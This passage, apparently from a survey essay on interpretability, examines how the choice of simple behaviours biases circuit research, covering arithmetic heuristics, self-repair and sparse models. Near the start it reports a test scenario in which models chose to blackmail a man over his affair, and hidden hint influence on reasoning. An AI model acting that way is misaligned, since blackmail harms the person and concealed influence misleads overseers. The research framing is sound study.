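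The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the researchers copied more sentences. They describe the hint's influence as subtle, diffuse and cumulative. In slides for a later talk, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sum up the result as "no single pivot point". Part of the effect may come from the model checking its work less, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

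Their study of another behaviour shows how a method can make sentences look more equally influential than they are. In a test scenario, models could blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. The researchers took 20 texts in which the model chose blackmail from each of four models, and resampled from every sentence. With the measure from *Thought Anchors*, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. But when the researchers removed a sentence, the model often made the same point later, so they counted only continuations in which the point never came back. With this stricter measure, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out, while statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect.

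The source of a replacement sentence also mattered. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. The models often ignored text that did not fit their reasoning. This resembles the problem with adding random noise in activation patching.

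### Averaging over a turn

Tone and topic extend beyond single sentences. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) looked for features that describe a whole conversational turn (one message from the user or the model). They averaged the internal state of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over all the tokens in a turn, then used the averages to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits such states into features. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from word to word and preserves properties of the whole message.

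One message in the data wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the answer is 88). One of the turn-averaged features was for wrong answers to puzzles of this kind. Features from an ordinary SAE, which works on single tokens, identified digits and arithmetic but not the mistake.

The researchers then had another language model judge which of two lists of features described a message more fully, and it preferred the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons. But when it had to pick out the right message among ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the best single-token list, because rare words identify a text better than its general character does. The judge's preference for turn-averaged features also fell to chance when the researchers wrote the start of its reply for it, a common technique.

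Turn-averaged features also make attribution graphs much smaller. Over four layers, a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes, compared with 128,000 for single-token features. The researchers used a turn-averaged graph to study a 14-turn conversation in which the model moved from refusing requests to complying, and finally to repeating itself. They traced the repetition back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. With single-token features, they traced it to chemical names and a data format. However, they chose this conversation and assembled the final diagram by hand. When they changed features in the model to test predicted effects, the predictions were less accurate for turn-averaged features than for single-token ones.

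They also tested a case where they knew the source of the behaviour. They wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and asked eight questions that each relied on one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence on the reply was always higher than for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication question, the share of the paragraph on showing one's working rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Single-token features gave similar figures. But the researchers averaged the effects over whole turns for both kinds of feature, so a strong effect on a few words would also look small.

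### Is the influence really spread out?

The studies of acronyms and rhymes found that a few heads or positions accounted for most of the behaviour, while the study of hints found small effects throughout the text. One explanation is that the behaviours differ. *Thought Anchors* supports this. Bogdan and colleagues used the same model and nearly the same resampling procedure as the study of hints, but on mathematics problems, and found sharp turning points, so the method can detect a decisive sentence when there is one.

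But the choice of texts also made a gradual result more likely. Macar and colleagues kept only texts in which the model never mentions the hint. This excluded sentences such as "The professor says B, so I'll go with that", which would probably have caused a sudden jump. Their finding applies to hidden influence, which may build up gradually because no single sentence reveals it.

Influence can also look spread out because the model has several ways to reach the same result. When Ma and Rui patched attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, no single head had a measurable effect on the rhyme, but patching five together switched 46% of the new lines to the other rhyme. Similarly, in the blackmail study, a point that the researchers had removed from the text often came back later. In both cases, testing one part at a time made a fairly concentrated influence look weak or evenly spread.

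A gradual effect on the text could also come from a small part of the model. The hint stays in the prompt while the model reasons, so the same few attention heads might read it at every sentence and bias each one slightly. Sentence-level resampling cannot detect this because it measures only the text. Researchers could test for it by blocking attention from the reasoning to the hint, one head at a time and then in groups, and checking whether a handful of heads carry most of the bias.

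## Which general beliefs could be products of the selection?

People use circuit studies to support general statements about language models, for example that their behaviours run on small circuits. The argument behind such a statement has three premises:

1. On the prompts they tested, researchers found a circuit with a certain property, such as being small.
2. The circuit explains the behaviour in general, and not only on those prompts.
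3. The behaviours that researchers studied resemble the rest in whatever gives a circuit this property.

If all three hold, most behaviours of language models have circuits with this property. Researchers usually have good evidence for what they found on their own prompts. They have weaker evidence that a circuit covers a whole behaviour, since many circuits fail on reworded prompts. They have the least evidence that unstudied behaviours resemble the studied ones, because they chose their cases for features that make clean circuits easier to find.

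### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 behaviours and 100 of them are crisp, meaning that each has a known one-token right answer and a simple rule that yields it. Researchers can find a clean circuit for 60% of the crisp behaviours and 10% of the others, and 95% of studies are about crisp ones.

| Behaviours | Number | With a clean circuit | Share of studies |
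|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | 100 | 60 | 19 in 20 |
| Other | 900 | 90 | 1 in 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 20 in 20 |

share of studies that succeed = 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% = 57.5%

share of behaviours with a clean circuit = 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15%

Even if every study were free of errors, a reader who took the studies' success rate as typical would overestimate the share of clean circuits almost fourfold.

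Researchers who knew both success rates could weight them by the size of each group and recover the 15%. But 20 studies would include only one on a behaviour that isn't crisp. From the crisp cases alone, the true share of behaviours with clean circuits could be anywhere from 6%, if no other behaviour has one, to 96%, if they all do. Real figures don't narrow this range. Anthropic researchers were satisfied with their explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they had chosen those prompts themselves.

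If clean circuits were equally common for crisp and less regular behaviours, it would not matter which behaviours researchers chose. A clean circuit for a crisp behaviour is weak evidence that other behaviours have clean circuits, but a messy one is much stronger evidence that others are messy too, because less regular behaviours are probably at least as messy.

### Small, localised circuits

The indirect object circuit uses 1.1% of GPT-2 small's head-position pairs, and the greater-than circuit has 11 components. If a behaviour has its own place in the model, the same components should matter on most of its prompts, and disabling them should harm that behaviour more than it harms others. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both predictions in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and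 two sets of science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers estimated the effect of every attention head and MLP layer and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept on at least half of its prompts. With one estimation method, this circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components kept for a single prompt, so the same components do recur across prompts. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points.

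Individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result to whole components, which recur but serve every task. Disabling a task's own neurons did far more harm than disabling another task's, but the neurons changed from prompt to prompt, with the recurring ones making up only about 4% of those kept for a single prompt. Neither result fits the idea of a small, fixed set of parts devoted to one behaviour, even though all six tasks have single-token answers.

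The test is imprecise because Li and Subramani disabled components by setting their output to zero, which removes everything a component does, not just its part in the task. But they reached the same conclusions when they used average outputs instead of zeros. Some of the overlap comes from a common core. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the circuits for a range of tasks and found that leaving out the network they all share cut each circuit to half its size or less.

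Another approach is to train models so that their circuits are small. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

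One of these circuits determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another detects its type. An attention head at the end of the text uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

This shows that very small circuits for such tasks are possible, and suggests that ordinary models use much larger ones even for tasks this simple. The tasks are also of the usual kind. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 of them by hand, each a choice between two next tokens, and chose the data types in one task to suit the tokenizer. They then interpreted three circuits in detail, chosen for "their apparent simplicity". They are unsure whether the method would scale, and accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that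 "fundamentally defy simple description".

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. The readable structure may therefore come from the unusual training rather than the behaviours.

### Rules a person could write

Redwood asked for behaviours to study whose answers a Python function could produce. But a model can give the answers a rule would produce without following the rule. Arithmetic is a good test because its rules are exact. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

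"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" reports a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96, but this did not show what method the model uses. In the middle and later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One raises the logits of the answers from 150 to 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. Others respond when a number in the prompt is even or lies in a certain range.

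Such neurons can together produce the answer to a subtraction. Suppose that one neuron adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another to all numbers that end in 8, and a third to all numbers from 155 to 165. None of them subtracts, but 158 is the only number whose logit all three increase.

The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. When they disabled all neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that the type should help with fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other types still supported the answer. Disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a particular prompt did far more damage than disabling the same number of other neurons.

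Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums. This account fits the models' mistakes reasonably well. Prompts the models got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts they got right, but these neurons together raised the right answer's logit slightly less.

This evidence is limited. The researchers defined the types themselves and warn that human ideas may have shaped them. All four models also have single tokens for multi-digit numbers, and a model that reads one digit at a time might do something closer to written arithmetic. Still, if a model does not follow the obvious rule for subtraction, there is little reason to assume it follows a rule for behaviours where nobody can state one.

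Recalling a fact may involve no rule. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The answer is one of three sports, each a single token. They isolated the part of the model that looks up the sport, five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how it works and largely gave up after six or seven person-months.

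They then argued that the kind of explanation they wanted may not exist. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into meaningful steps, such as "this name occurs twice". Such steps exist only if what a model learns about some examples helps with others. Knowing LeBron James's team does not help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. There may be no better description of this neuron than a list of its outputs for all the athletes.

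The argument applies fully only to pure memorisation, and even the athletes are not a pure case, since the last part of a name gives some clue to the sport. Google DeepMind calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares it to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a speaker has to memorise "children". It may also be possible to explain a model's knowledge of a fact in another way, such as by tracing which training texts the model learned it from. But a behaviour with one known answer and a clear score can evidently lack a readable mechanism.

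### The role of attention heads

The indirect object circuit may make attention heads look more important in language models than they are. It consists entirely of heads, but Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers run normally, so MLPs could not appear in it. The task also favours heads, because the model has to copy the answer from earlier in the sentence.

For other crisp behaviours, MLP layers matter more. They make the comparison in the greater-than task and look up the athletes' sports. In arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues found that very few heads are important, and that each copies information from one position to the end of the prompt. From about the middle of Llama 3 8B onwards, the circuit contains only MLP layers.

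Automatically found circuits also contain many MLP layers. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, every circuit includes every MLP layer. Li and Subramani report that MLP layers are only about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B but up to 41% of a circuit. With one method, they made up more than 90% of the circuits in two Gemma models.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because an MLP layer counts as one component but is far larger than a head. They also depend on the method. Li and Subramani used two methods, and their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. The division of work between heads and MLP layers is therefore uncertain, but the belief that heads do most of the work comes largely from studying copying tasks and leaving the MLP layers intact. Attribution graphs have the opposite bias, because they leave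 attention unexplained.

### Compensation for missing parts

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the right name, other heads took over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, investigated whether this also happens on ordinary text. In models from several families, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text. For most of their experiments they used a million tokens of the Pile. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the loss of the head's own direct contribution to it:

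self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the part of the 0.5 that the rest of the model made up for.

They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of all these models, so it is not limited to sentences about Mary and John. But it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated and the prediction improved. These averages cover only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributes most, and the measure excludes any effect a head has through later components.

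Some of the compensation involves no other head. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales its running total according to the total's size. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's contribution

Here r is the old scaling factor divided by the new one. If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and r is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, instead of −0.5 without rescaling. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough guide. Some neurons also compensate, because they normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less when the head is gone.

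Results on general text also change the interpretation of the "backup" name movers. Rushing and Nanda found cases where these heads copy names even when the main name movers are intact. They look like backups on the indirect object task because earlier heads have already done the copying there. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that one of them added 0.07 to the logit difference on that task in the intact model and 0.21 with the main name movers removed.

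A measurement with and without the main heads cannot show whether a backup switches on or was responding to them all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the signal gradually. They gave four models pairs of true and false statements and located one or two neurons in each model that carry just over half of its preference for the right verdict. They then varied the strength of this signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and found a straight-line relationship for 68 of the 81 later parts they tested:

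contribution of a later part = baseline + slope × strength of the signal

If the baseline is −0.5 and the slope is −1, the part contributes −1.5 when the signal is normal, −0.5 when researchers remove the signal, and 0.5 when they reverse it. The part opposes the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal weakens this opposition. Ahmad and colleagues found 52 such "counterweights", while the other 16 parts reinforced the signal. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

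This explanation is tidier than the noisy results from ordinary text, but the researchers found it on matched pairs of statements that the models judge correctly. They also selected later parts of the models whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. These choices could have produced the regularity. Testing it on ordinary text would require some substitute for the matched pairs.

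Even within one model, more than one process may be involved in the response to removing heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the removed heads must influence the backup heads at least partly by other routes.

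The belief that models compensate therefore holds outside the classic tasks. The evidence does not support the stronger idea that models keep dedicated spare heads.

### Reuse across tasks

If every behaviour had its own circuit, understanding a few of them would be of little use. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for shared parts in GPT-2 medium by comparing the indirect object task with a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt for the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil.

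The indirect-object and colour circuits shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the middle, where inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task, while other heads direct them towards the right object in the colour task. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly.

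Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the logits of wrong answers to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the logits, as expected from the indirect object circuit. This is good evidence that the heads work together in the same way on both tasks. It is less impressive as a repair than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide which colours were wrong.

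The researchers picked the two tasks because they suspected a similar process behind them. Both tasks end with copying a word from a short list. The researchers traced only connections between heads, so they could not compare the roles of the MLP layers. Unlike these two tasks, greater-than has a circuit in GPT-2 small that, they report, shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit.

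Li and Subramani found much more sharing across their six tasks, with an average overlap of 0.56 between the circuits of two different tasks under one method. But unrelated tasks also shared most of their parts, so such sharing does not show that two tasks involve a similar computation. In Llama 3.2 3B, the shared parts were mainly MLP layers, along with a few heads with general roles. At the level of neurons, only closely related tasks overlapped, which is better evidence of a similar computation.

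Similar answer formats can also create overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares a symbolic task with a version in ordinary language. The paper notes that the shared heads might handle the evidence or only the answer, since both tasks need a yes or no. It concludes that researchers should not presume either reuse or its absence in a new setting. The same caution applies to the classic tasks, whose single-token answers may involve the same final steps.

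Circuit reuse is more informative when it predicts behaviour. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a separately found reference circuit to predict whether a model can do the same arithmetic with numbers in another format, such as words instead of digits. This tests whether a shared circuit matters for behaviour, although arithmetic is again a clear-cut case.

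### What the usual defences protect

Researchers defend the study of crisp behaviours as a source of existence proofs, since one well-explained case is enough to show that something can happen. The indirect object study, for example, shows that a model trained only to predict text can contain a mechanism with several identifiable steps. A single case can also refute a claim about all behaviours, as the arithmetic results do for the belief that models follow the obvious rule whenever there is one. But explaining any number of crisp behaviours would not show that a finding is typical, or that the methods would work on a behaviour chosen at random.

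Another defence is that known circuits help to calibrate new tools. Researchers can then justifiably reject a tool that fails on an easy case, though a pass is evidence only about similar behaviours. They also have reason for distrust when tools disagree, as the two methods that Li and Subramani compared did. But calibration can also introduce bias, because a tool tuned to return compact circuits may return one even when a behaviour depends on thousands of small contributions.

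The defence based on reuse is that easy cases contain parts that also operate in hard ones. It works for claims about a part once researchers have tested that part elsewhere. For example, studies on ordinary text showed that the name movers and the head that suppresses copying have functions beyond the indirect object task. However, knowing the parts is not enough to explain how a model combines them to summarise a report, or how much other parts contribute. The defence is also weaker for behaviours like greater-than, whose heads barely overlap with those of the best-known circuit.

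Gao and colleagues offer a version of this defence for their sparse models, which they hope share patterns with ordinary ones. They tested it with a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls in a long text, so they predicted that the model would wrongly close a long nested list with only one bracket. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The result is evidence that sparse and ordinary models handle this task similarly, but not that the similarity extends to larger models or to tasks without a simple rule.
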